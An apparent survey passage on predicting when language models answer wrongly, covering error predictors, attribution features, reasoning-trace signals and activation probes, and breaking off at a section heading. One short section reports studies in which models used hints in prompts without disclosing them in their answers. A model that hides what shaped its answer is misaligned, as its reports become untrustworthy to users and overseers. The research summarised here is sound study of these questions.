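Raising coverage from 48.2% to 56.1% means answering about 630 more of the 8,000 questions at the same accuracy. Adding an error predictor accounted for 5.4 of the 7.8 points gained, and the second domain added the rest. The best version closed only about 29% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking. The known-domain examples were more useful for training the error predictor than for retraining the base model at every sample size Kamath and colleagues tried.

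The slow Bayesian approximation from the first section, which runs the base model 30 times per question, improved coverage further. Using the answer's average probability over those runs, without an error predictor, gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the seven-feature predictor. An error predictor that used features from the 30 runs reached 60.0% coverage.

### Why it worked and when it doesn't

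MaxProb was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. At a score of 0.6, about 45% of the answers to these questions were correct, compared with 80% on SQuAD. The error predictor narrowed this gap by giving those answers lower scores, even though it had not been trained on the unknown domain. Withholding every answer to an unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, because the base model got 40% to 50% of the questions right in most of the other datasets.

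Kamath and colleagues then removed features to see which ones mattered. Removing all five probabilities lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%, so the error predictor depended heavily on the base model's own scores. Removing only the top probability lowered coverage by 0.6 points, presumably because the next four contain much of the same information. Removing the answer's length also had little effect.

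Passage length contributed 4.3 points, more than half of the total gain over MaxProb. Length reflects how many possible wrong answers a passage contains. It also differs greatly between datasets, so it helps identify which dataset a question came from. It may not help identify a question's source in a product whose passages are all about the same length.

The choice of known domain also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other most, and NewsQA helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Developers therefore need to guess roughly what kind of unfamiliar questions their users will ask.

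The advantage over MaxProb almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. Developers who have examples from the test domain would do better to retrain the base model on them than to train an error predictor. Retraining, with MaxProb as the score, gave an AURC of 16.35, against 17.87 for the error predictor. Kamath and colleagues also found that many of the confident "errors" were valid answers that exact matching had rejected, and that low scores were a poor sign that a question had no answer in its passage.

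### Richer features and other tasks

Two years before Kamath and colleagues, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had built an error predictor for models that turn instructions into programs. One of their datasets, IFTTT, contains requests such as "email me if the window opens". The other, DJANGO, contains descriptions of lines of Python code. They used three groups of features:

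- *Model uncertainty* included the output's probability and how much that probability changed when they disturbed the model with random noise.
- *Data uncertainty* measured how unfamiliar the input was, for example by counting words that were missing from the training data.
- *Input uncertainty* measured whether several different outputs were almost equally likely, as happens when "9 o'clock" could mean morning or evening.

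They fed the features to gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Because an IFTTT program can be partly right, they trained the trees to predict a quality score instead of right or wrong. The rank correlation between confidence and quality was 0.625 on IFTTT, compared with 0.477 for the output's probability alone. On DJANGO it was 0.793, compared with 0.694.

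One feature, the variation under random noise, gave much of this improvement by itself. Its correlation with quality was 0.59 on IFTTT and 0.78 on DJANGO, close to that of the full combination. Removing the data-uncertainty features made the least difference. Dong and colleagues explain that most of their test examples resembled the training data, so there was little unfamiliar input to detect.

In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) thought that lengths and probabilities contain too little information about the question, so they added an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that the base model computes from the question and passage to represent their content. On a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions, coverage at 80% accuracy was 49.2% with MaxProb, 53.4% with 17 features in Kamath and colleagues' style, and 59.1% with those features plus the embedding. On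 four other datasets, the same three methods reached 45.9%, 51.5% and 56.5%. Translating the passage into another language and back, then adding an embedding of the reworded version, raised coverage by another point or two.

The gains were less dependable in harder tests. Zhang and colleagues used passages with an added misleading sentence. The embedding raised coverage from 25.4% to 35.8% if the error predictor had trained on such passages, but only from 24.7% to 26.8% if it had trained on ordinary ones. When the base model had to find its own passages, the improvement over its internal scores was small, from 28.9% to 30.5%.

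Zhang and colleagues also trained an error predictor whose only input was an embedding of the question and passage from a general-purpose language model. On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, it correctly classified 63.5% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 58.2% for MaxProb and 62.6% for the 17 features. Its accuracy may come more from distinguishing the datasets than from judging individual questions. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of the embeddings, the two datasets were almost completely separate, but right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. With the accuracies that Kamath and colleagues measured, 81% on SQuAD and 45% on HotpotQA, a rule that called every SQuAD answer right and every HotpotQA answer wrong would be correct 68% of the time. The two papers used different samples of HotpotQA, so this is only a rough comparison.

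### A comparison on 17 datasets

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, asked whether any method reliably beats MaxProb. They used 17 datasets covering three tasks: question answering, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They tested each BERT base model on new examples from its own dataset, examples from unfamiliar datasets, and *adversarial* examples designed to mislead it. Each cell of the table gives AURC × 100, first for MaxProb and then for a random forest like that of Kamath and colleagues; lower values are better.

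| Base model trained on | Same dataset | Unfamiliar datasets | Adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | 6.71 → 6.15 | 46.73 → 45.93 | 33.69 → 33.27 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 2.78 → 2.57 | 23.34 → 22.47 | 32.40 → 33.00 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 5.47 → 5.16 | 16.48 → 14.16 | 28.39 → 29.57 |
| DNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 7.36 → 3.88 | 53.59 → 52.35 | 51.85 → 52.91 |
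| QQP (same meaning?) | 2.00 → 2.04 | 31.72 → 31.09 | 60.90 → 61.22 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 6.13 → 6.17 | 40.46 → 39.82 | 63.88 → 64.99 |

The random forest usually helped a little on ordinary data, but it did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data for five of the six base models. Varshney and colleagues concluded that no existing method beat MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin. The methods they tried included other kinds of error predictor and running the base model many times.

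This is consistent with the findings of Kamath and colleagues. Varshney and colleagues trained their error predictors only on familiar data and tested them on each unfamiliar dataset separately. An error predictor that helps mainly by telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones is of little use in such a test.

The one large gain, on DNLI, came from the base model's uneven accuracy across answers. The model was right 94% of the time when it answered "follows", 91% when it answered "contradicts", and only 76% when it answered "neutral". The random forest received the predicted answer as a feature, so it could learn that "neutral" was more likely to be wrong. An error predictor can be very useful when the base model has a regular weakness that its probabilities don't reflect.

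Varshney and colleagues also trained a BERT model to predict errors directly from the input text, without the base model's probabilities. It did much worse than MaxProb in most tests. On SQuAD, its AURC was 14.72, compared with 6.71 for MaxProb. Zhang and colleagues' text-only predictor had beaten MaxProb, but on a mixture of datasets, where it helps to recognize which dataset a question came from.

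### Error predictors for current generative models

BERT picks an answer from a passage, whereas current language models write their own. Many of these models are available only through an API, which lets other programs send questions and receive answers. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for each token and its most likely alternatives, often up to 20.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) describes an error predictor designed for this limited information. At each position in the answer, the predictor ranks the candidate tokens by probability and computes −p log₂ p for each. If the two likeliest candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, these values are 0.36 and 0.46. For each rank, the features are the average and maximum of this value over the whole answer, so ten candidates give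 20 features. The maximum is meant to catch a single uncertain position in an answer that otherwise has little uncertainty. Logistic regression then learns the weights from hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. Moslonka and colleagues report better detection than existing methods from a single answer per question. Using only ten candidates loses very little information, because in 180,000 tokens from one model, the candidates beyond the tenth typically had a combined probability below 0.0001.

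Averages and maximums ignore the order of the tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, kept the order by using a recurrent network, which processes the log-probabilities one position at a time and carries information forward from earlier positions. They trained it on about 60,000 labelled answers from four kinds of task and tested it on ten kinds. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a detector identifies right answers and wrong ones. The network scored 0.670, compared with 0.430 for logistic regression and 0.418 for boosted trees on summary statistics.

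That gap probably overstates the value of token order. Random guessing in proportion to the two classes would score 0.507, so the summary-based predictors did worse than chance. Shapiro and colleagues used one threshold for all ten kinds of task, which could explain part of the failure if it suited some tasks badly. The test also differs from ordinary error prediction because Llama 3.1-8B supplied the probabilities for texts from various other sources. For Llama's own answers, the network's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD but only 0.65 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Published values for semantic entropy on the same two datasets are 0.55 and 0.78, so the better method depends on the data.

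An error predictor of this kind works only for the base model it was trained on. Shapiro and colleagues took the network trained on Llama's probabilities and tested it on Qwen 2.5-7B's, and its score fell from 0.670 to 0.540. When they tested a Qwen-trained network on Llama's probabilities, its score fell from 0.627 to 0.51, about the level of random guessing. Retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor.

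When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the way its uncertainty rises or falls along the reasoning also helps predict whether the answer will be right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes classifiers that use this pattern. They could predict whether the final answer would be right relatively early in the text. Their AUROC was up to 59% higher than that of Self-Certainty, an existing score based on output probabilities.

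*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) combines existing scores instead of looking for a better one. The features include the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and three scores (one is semantic entropy) that measure agreement among 20 extra answers. They also include whether the model correctly answered the 20 most similar questions in a labelled collection. A logistic regression or a random forest then predicts whether the answer is correct. The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1.

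| Dataset | Model's own estimate | Best agreement score | Own estimate and similar questions | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

Across these datasets and three sizes of GPT-4.1, the full error predictor beat the best single score in 11 of 12 cases, typically by about 0.03. Mbacke and colleagues report whichever of the two classifiers did better, which may slightly inflate the results. The model's own estimate was stronger on the two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, and the agreement scores were much stronger on SimpleQA. The full predictor did well on all the datasets, so a developer wouldn't have to know in advance which score to trust.

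Adding the similar questions to the model's own estimate helped little, changing AUROC by between −0.001 and +0.035 in the 12 cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining scores, while the 20 extra answers took most of the computation.

The error predictor also improved calibration, but temperature scaling, a much simpler method that fits one number, was sometimes enough. On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1's own estimates had an expected calibration error of 0.322. The error predictor reduced it to 0.029 and temperature scaling to 0.016. On SimpleQA, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error only from 0.325 to 0.183, while the error predictor reduced it to 0.040.

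Pawar and colleagues found a less consistent advantage. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on up to seven datasets each, which gave 26 usable combinations of model and dataset. Their main error predictor, a logistic regression on token probabilities and semantic scores, was best or tied for best in 11 of the 26 and within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20, so it was a fairly safe choice. With GPT-5.4, however, methods that needed no labelled training answers were best or tied on six of the seven datasets. On SQuAD, a formula based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.678 for the best version of the error predictor.

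The datasets were small, with 30 to 200 labelled questions each, and the leading method's margin of error always overlapped with at least one other method's. Mbacke and colleagues started from 4,326 to 10,000 questions per dataset, which may be one reason their error predictors outperformed other methods more often.

The error predictor also had less information from GPT-5.4, because the API returned the probability of only one candidate per token. In a separate test on questions about finance and law, Pawar and colleagues raised the average AUROC of their error predictors from 0.634 to 0.741 by using three candidates instead of one. The same change made no difference on SQuAD.

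## Adding explanations of the model's behaviour

A base model's probabilities show how likely it is to give an answer, but not which words in the input led to that answer. Suppose a question asks for a date in one town's history, and the passage describes two towns. The base model might give the wrong town's date with high probability, even though the town's name in the question had almost no effect on the answer. An error predictor that could measure this effect could use it to lower the answer's score.

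Explanation features provide such measurements. Ye and Durrett (2021) tested them on question answering in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, before Baan and colleagues included them as the second kind of input in their 2024 proposal.

### How much each word matters

*Feature attribution* gives each input word a number for its influence on a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two attribution methods that work without access to the base model's internals. Both mask many different sets of words, record the base model's probability for its original answer each time, and fit a linear model to the results:

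g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and φᵢ is the word's attribution. The fit looks for the attributions that minimize

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum is over the masked versions of the input. For each version, f(z) is the base model's probability and π(z) is the version's weight. Ω(g) penalizes large attributions.

As an invented example, take the passage "Dalby built its harbor in 1871. Torvik built its harbor in 1902." The question is "When did Dalby build its harbor?" and the base model wrongly answers "1902". Masking two of the question's words in every combination might give these results:

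| Visible words | Probability of "1902" |
|---|---|
| "Dalby" and "harbor" | 0.86 |
| "harbor" only | 0.85 |
| "Dalby" only | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.47 |

If all four versions count equally and there is no penalty, each word's attribution is its average effect. Showing "Dalby" adds 0.01 to the probability when "harbor" is visible and 0.03 when it isn't, so its attribution is 0.02. The attribution of "harbor" is 0.37, so the answer depends on the question being about a harbor but hardly at all on which town it names.

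LIME and SHAP differ in π(z). LIME gives the most weight to versions close to the original text. SHAP gives the most weight to versions with nearly all or nearly none of the words visible:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where k of the n words are visible and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For a ten-word input, a version with one visible word counts 70 times as much as a version with five. These weights make the attributions equal to Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it.

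### From word weights to a confidence score

Different questions contain different words, so a random forest can't learn much from the attribution of a single word such as "Dalby". Ye and Durrett therefore tagged each word with its part of speech and whether it appeared in the question, passage or answer, then added up the attributions for each combination. These totals are used as features, such as the total attribution of proper nouns in the question or of verbs in the passage.

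This gave 78 explanation features. Ye and Durrett added them to Kamath and colleagues' seven features and to 78 features that describe the same tags without attributions. Their base model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on SQuAD. They labelled 500 of its answers to questions from a new domain and trained a random forest on all 163 features to predict which answers were right.

In the harbor example, "Dalby" is the only proper noun in the question, so the feature's value is 0.02. For the question "Who founded Dalby?", which the base model answers correctly, the value might be 0.45. If low values usually went with wrong answers among the 500 examples, the random forest might give the harbor answer a confidence score of 0.2 and the founder answer 0.9. MaxProb could be 0.86 for both.

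### What the explanations added

Ye and Durrett tested the method on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and an adversarial version of SQuAD. In adversarial SQuAD, each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. The table shows the area under the curve of F1 against coverage, averaged over 20 random splits. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, so a partly right answer gets partial credit. A higher area is better, but even a perfect ranking can't reach 100, because full coverage includes the base model's wrong answers.

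| Test questions | Labelled examples | MaxProb | Kamath features | Plus tags, no attributions | Plus LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 500 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 100 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| TriviaQA | 500 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
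| HotpotQA | 100 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

The last two columns show how much the explanations alone add. With 500 examples, attributions added about six and a half points on adversarial SQuAD but only one to two points on the other datasets. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three. Ye and Durrett suspect this is because SHAP emphasizes nearly empty inputs, which may not be meaningful questions.

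On adversarial SQuAD, the quarter of answers the system trusted most had an average F1 of 72.4 with MaxProb and 92.3 with LIME, which is as high as the base model's average on ordinary SQuAD. The sentences added to the passages usually name the wrong person or place, and the random forest relied most on the attribution of proper nouns in the question. But this test suits the method unusually well, because every passage contains the same kind of misleading sentence, as did the 500 training examples. The smaller gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are a better guide to ordinary use.

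With only 100 labelled examples, LIME still beat MaxProb on all three datasets, though by less than a point on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The other two error predictors did worse than MaxProb on those datasets.

Ye and Durrett also trained the LIME predictor on one new domain and tested it on another. It beat MaxProb in both directions between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by 1.2 and 1.3 points. It always did worse than MaxProb when transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD. For example, what the random forest learned about the traps in adversarial SQuAD didn't apply to the ordinary questions in TriviaQA, where it scored 72.9, compared with 76.7 for MaxProb.

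The results were better on mixtures of SQuAD and an unknown domain, like those Kamath and colleagues used. LIME had the best score for every pair of domains, and using attributions with the tags scored 0.5 to 6.6 points higher than using the tags alone. The largest gains were again on adversarial SQuAD. Its passages are about as long as ordinary SQuAD's, so passage length, which had helped Kamath and colleagues so much, couldn't distinguish the two.

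Developers who can change the base model can instead fine-tune it on 500 labelled examples. Fine-tuning with MaxProb as the score reached 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above LIME. LIME was ahead only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6. Explanation features are therefore mainly useful when the base model can't be changed, for instance because it is available only through an API.

### The cost, and using explanations only in training

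Ye and Durrett ran the base model on 2,048 masked versions of each question, whereas semantic entropy usually needs 10 to 20 answers. When a provider charges for every call, a gain of one or two points is unlikely to justify thousands of calls per question. Ye and Durrett acknowledge the problem and suggest the method for cases where users pay for access to a model but not for each query.

Two other methods avoid this cost by using explanations only while training the base model. They change its own probabilities instead of adding an error predictor. Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, start from the idea that if no word points strongly to any answer, the model shouldn't be confident. They calculate attributions from the model's attention weights and gradients, and multiply their overall size by the model's top probability to get a value t for each training example.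 For each pair of a wrongly classified example i and a correctly classified example j, they add a penalty to the training objective:

max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ)²

If t is 0.8 for the wrong example and 0.5 for the right one, the penalty is 0.09. If the right example has the higher value, there is no penalty.

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, use explanations to choose which training examples to blend. A blend might combine 70% of one example's internal representation with 30% of another's, with their labels mixed in the same proportions. Training on blends discourages extreme probabilities. The method pairs examples that are easy for the model with hard ones, and uses *saliency maps*, which are gradient-based attributions, to find the most similar and most dissimilar partners.

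Li and colleagues compared their method with Park and Caragea's using BERT. On SNLI, the expected calibration error was 2.54% with ordinary training, 1.29% with Park and Caragea's method and 1.11% with Li and colleagues'. On HellaSwag, an unfamiliar dataset, it was 12.62% with ordinary training, 5.49% with Park and Caragea's method and 11.64% with Li and colleagues'. After temperature scaling, Li and colleagues' method had a lower error on HellaSwag than Park and Caragea's, at 2.11% against 4.11%.

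These methods need no extra computation once the model is in use, but they require access to its weights, and the evidence for them concerns calibration, not ranking. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with Ye and Durrett's because producing the attributions would have taken too much computation.

### Whether attributions need to be accurate

LIME and SHAP attributions only approximate each word's effect on a prediction. Their linear model adds up the effects of single words, so it can't fully represent a prediction that depends on a combination of words. They also rely on the base model's response to text with many words missing, which may differ from its response to normal text. Li and colleagues list the limited reliability of attributions as a weakness of their method.

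Inaccurate attributions can still predict errors, as long as they differ between right and wrong answers. Ye and Durrett tested this by comparing the tag features with and without attributions. Accuracy matters more if a developer uses the attributions to find out why the base model made a mistake.

### Explanations that models write themselves

Current language models can explain their answers in words, which requires generating some extra text rather than running the model thousands more times. They can write a *rationale*, a short justification that accompanies the answer. *Reasoning models* are trained to write a longer *reasoning trace* before they answer. An error predictor can use features of either kind of text.

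*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to Ye and Durrett's work. The researchers had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet classify what teachers were doing in math lessons, such as restating a student's remark or pressing for reasons. The models gave a short rationale for each classification, and experts' classifications served as the correct answers. Using only the words of the rationale, a random forest correctly predicted whether the classification was right in 81% of cases. Based on the study's other figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in about 54%.

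Rationales for wrong classifications contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and were usually longer. Rationales for correct ones contained more causal words, such as "because".

Part of this result may come from the random forest learning which classifications are often wrong, since a rationale's words can reveal which classification the model chose. "Verbatim", for instance, suggests that the teacher was restating a remark. Varshney and colleagues' error predictor could similarly learn that "neutral" was a risky answer. Several models classified the same remarks, so the random split could put one remark in both the training and the test data, which would also make the task easier.

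### The length of a reasoning trace

The simplest feature of a reasoning trace is its length. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used it as a confidence score in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, with shorter traces scoring higher. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC averaged 0.73 over ten datasets and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. Length did about as well as asking the model to state its confidence. The sum of the two scores did best in 110 of 120 tests on four models, all derived from Qwen2.5.

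Hard questions lead to longer traces and more errors, but difficulty only partly explains the link between length and errors. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted errors among questions of similar difficulty. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues had ten models answer each question 16 times. For most models, shorter traces were more accurate even among attempts at the same question.

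Feng and colleagues found a more consistent predictor in the share of reasoning steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. When they generated 64 answers to each problem from a math competition and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy rose by up to 10%. Measuring this share takes much more computation than measuring length, because another language model has to read each trace and map its steps. Length may predict errors mainly because long traces often contain failed attempts. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares traces that follow the same plan and differ only in how much text they use to write it out. Among these traces, length has almost no connection with accuracy.

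Length predicts errors much better on some tasks than on others. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models and found that length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on math problems with open answers, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. For all eight models, the AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH-500, the main math benchmark. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes an error predictor for models behind an API, reports an AUROC of only 0.57 for response length.

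### Hedging

Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" may mostly be another way to measure length, even though these words seem like a more direct sign of doubt. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807. Removing the part that length could explain lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length gave 0.611.

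Other studies found some differences between wrong and right traces that length does not explain. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports more self-contradiction in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also controls for length, and finds more frequent hedging in wrong traces on one reasoning task but no clear difference on another.

Training models to reason makes hedging more common without making it more informative. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that expressions of doubt were three to seven times as common in reasoning models. Separately, they compared several attempts at the same math problems by two versions of one model. Attempts that expressed doubt were nine percentage points less accurate than the others for the ordinary version,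 but about as accurate for the reasoning version.

Nyandwi and colleagues also found that accuracy was very strongly associated with whether the certainty expressed in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning. But GPT-4o judged this match after seeing the correct answer, so an error predictor couldn't use it as a feature in practice.

A more promising approach compares how often the model expresses doubt with how often it says it is checking its work. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) divides the number of hedging expressions by one more than the number of checking expressions, such as "let me verify". With six hedges, the ratio is 2 if there are two checks and 6 if there are none. A higher ratio means less confidence. The table shows the average AUROC for seven models on three multiple-choice datasets.

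| Confidence score | AUROC | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.696 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 1 |
| Hedge-to-check ratio | 0.751 | 1 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 1 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 | 1 |

The best combination beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute, but its lead over length and stated confidence could be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues also found that answers were right 96% of the time when the trace contained no hedging, compared with about 80% overall. A quarter of the questions had such traces.

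That figure comes from pooling the models, and 60% of the traces without hedging came from two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A short trace also has less room for hedging, so length may explain part of the result. The rule failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose API returned only a summary of the reasoning. Only 7 of its 775 summaries contained no hedging, and the answer was right in 4 of those 7 cases.

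Hedging in the final answer is a weaker sign. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Agreement between attempts

Comparing the answers from several traces is more reliable than examining one trace, but it takes more compute. Althoubi generated eight answers to each problem and calculated the entropy of the answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, this score had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model. He then used MATH-500 to train an error predictor that combined six features, including agreement, length, hedging and token probabilities. The predictor did no better than agreement alone on the four other benchmarks.

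Reasoning can also make agreement between answers less trustworthy, because a model may repeat the same mistake more often, and semantic entropy misses repeated mistakes. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning trace. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks.

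### What written explanations leave out

A model's account of its reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, put hints, some of them wrong, in their prompts and found that models often adopted simple hints without mentioning them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares reasoning traces with final answers. In 55% of its cases, the trace mentioned a hint and the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. An error predictor that reads only the final answer would miss many of these mentions.

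Ahtisham and colleagues use rationales to predict errors without assuming that the rationales describe how a model reached its answer. Like attributions, rationales only need to differ between right and wrong answers. That difference may shrink as models write better. The team's random forest detected errors by o3 and GPT-5 more easily than errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose rationales for wrong answers may have read more like those for right ones. The team therefore recommends combining rationales with other signals.

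## Reading the model's internal activations

A base model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called an *activation vector* or hidden state. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses one of these vectors to predict whether an answer is right, so it can use information that doesn't appear in the output.

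### Training a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. The base model answers a set of questions, and a grader labels each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the developers record the activation vector h at one chosen layer and token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, h contains 3,584 numbers.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of those numbers (together, θ) and a constant b.
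4. For a new answer, the output of the regression is the confidence score:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

θ·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Suppose h had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.1. Then θ·h plus the constant would be 0.7, and the confidence score would be 0.67.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, choose θ and b to minimize

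(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b)) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first part is large when the probe is confident and mistaken. The second part penalizes large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorize a few hundred labelled answers.

An even simpler probe subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. This gives a direction, and the score is how far a new activation lies along it. The score ranks answers but isn't a probability. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that 160 labelled questions were enough for solid results and that 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

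Probes add very little computation because the base model computes the activations anyway. But developers need access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. They also have to refit the probe whenever further training changes the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* before using a probe to decide which answers to withhold.

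When a model's activations are not accessible, researchers can have a second, open model read the finished answer and probe that model instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained a single probe of this kind on data that included answers from two closed models and four open ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.866 on answers from the closed models and 0.913 on answers from the open ones. Such a probe detects errors in the text but gives no information about the internal state of the model that wrote it.

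### Which layer and which token

Middle and later layers usually work best. In the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, performance was poor in the early layers and leveled off around the midpoint, and the best layer was typically in the second half. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) also got better results from intermediate layers than from the last one. They attribute this to the last layers preparing the next token and discarding information about confidence that isn't needed for it.

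The choice of token can matter more. Earlier probes often read the last token of the answer, but in a long answer that token may have little to do with the fact being tested. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead read the *exact answer tokens*, the words that make the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows AUROC for two of their four models. WinoBias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to.

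| Confidence score | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: WinoBias | Mistral 7B: math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: WinoBias | Llama 3 8B: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
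| Probe, exact answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The gain over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. Part of this gain comes from choosing the right tokens and doesn't depend on activations. For Mistral on TriviaQA, restricting the lowest output score to the exact answer tokens raised that score's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75.

Finding these tokens takes an extra step, for which Orgad and colleagues used another language model. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), GPT-4o located them with 96.6% accuracy. Because the signal is concentrated in these tokens, researchers also train probes to flag single wrong phrases in long answers.

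### Before or after the answer

A probe can predict errors from the activations at the end of the question, so the system can send questions the base model is likely to get wrong to a stronger model before the base model writes anything. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal of correctness at the end of the question. The signal weakened as the answer began, then peaked at the exact answer tokens.

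Predicting errors works better after the model has answered than from the question alone. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two on three models and four question-answering datasets, using small neural networks instead of logistic regression. Using the answer raised the AUROC in all 12 cases, by 1.2 to 6.9 points on a scale of 100. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 87.3 from the question alone and 94.0 with the answer, compared with 78.5 for semantic entropy.

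A probe that reads only the question gives the same score to every answer the model might write, so it can estimate how hard the question is for the model but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such a probe could still predict whether a program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

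### Activations that control the answer

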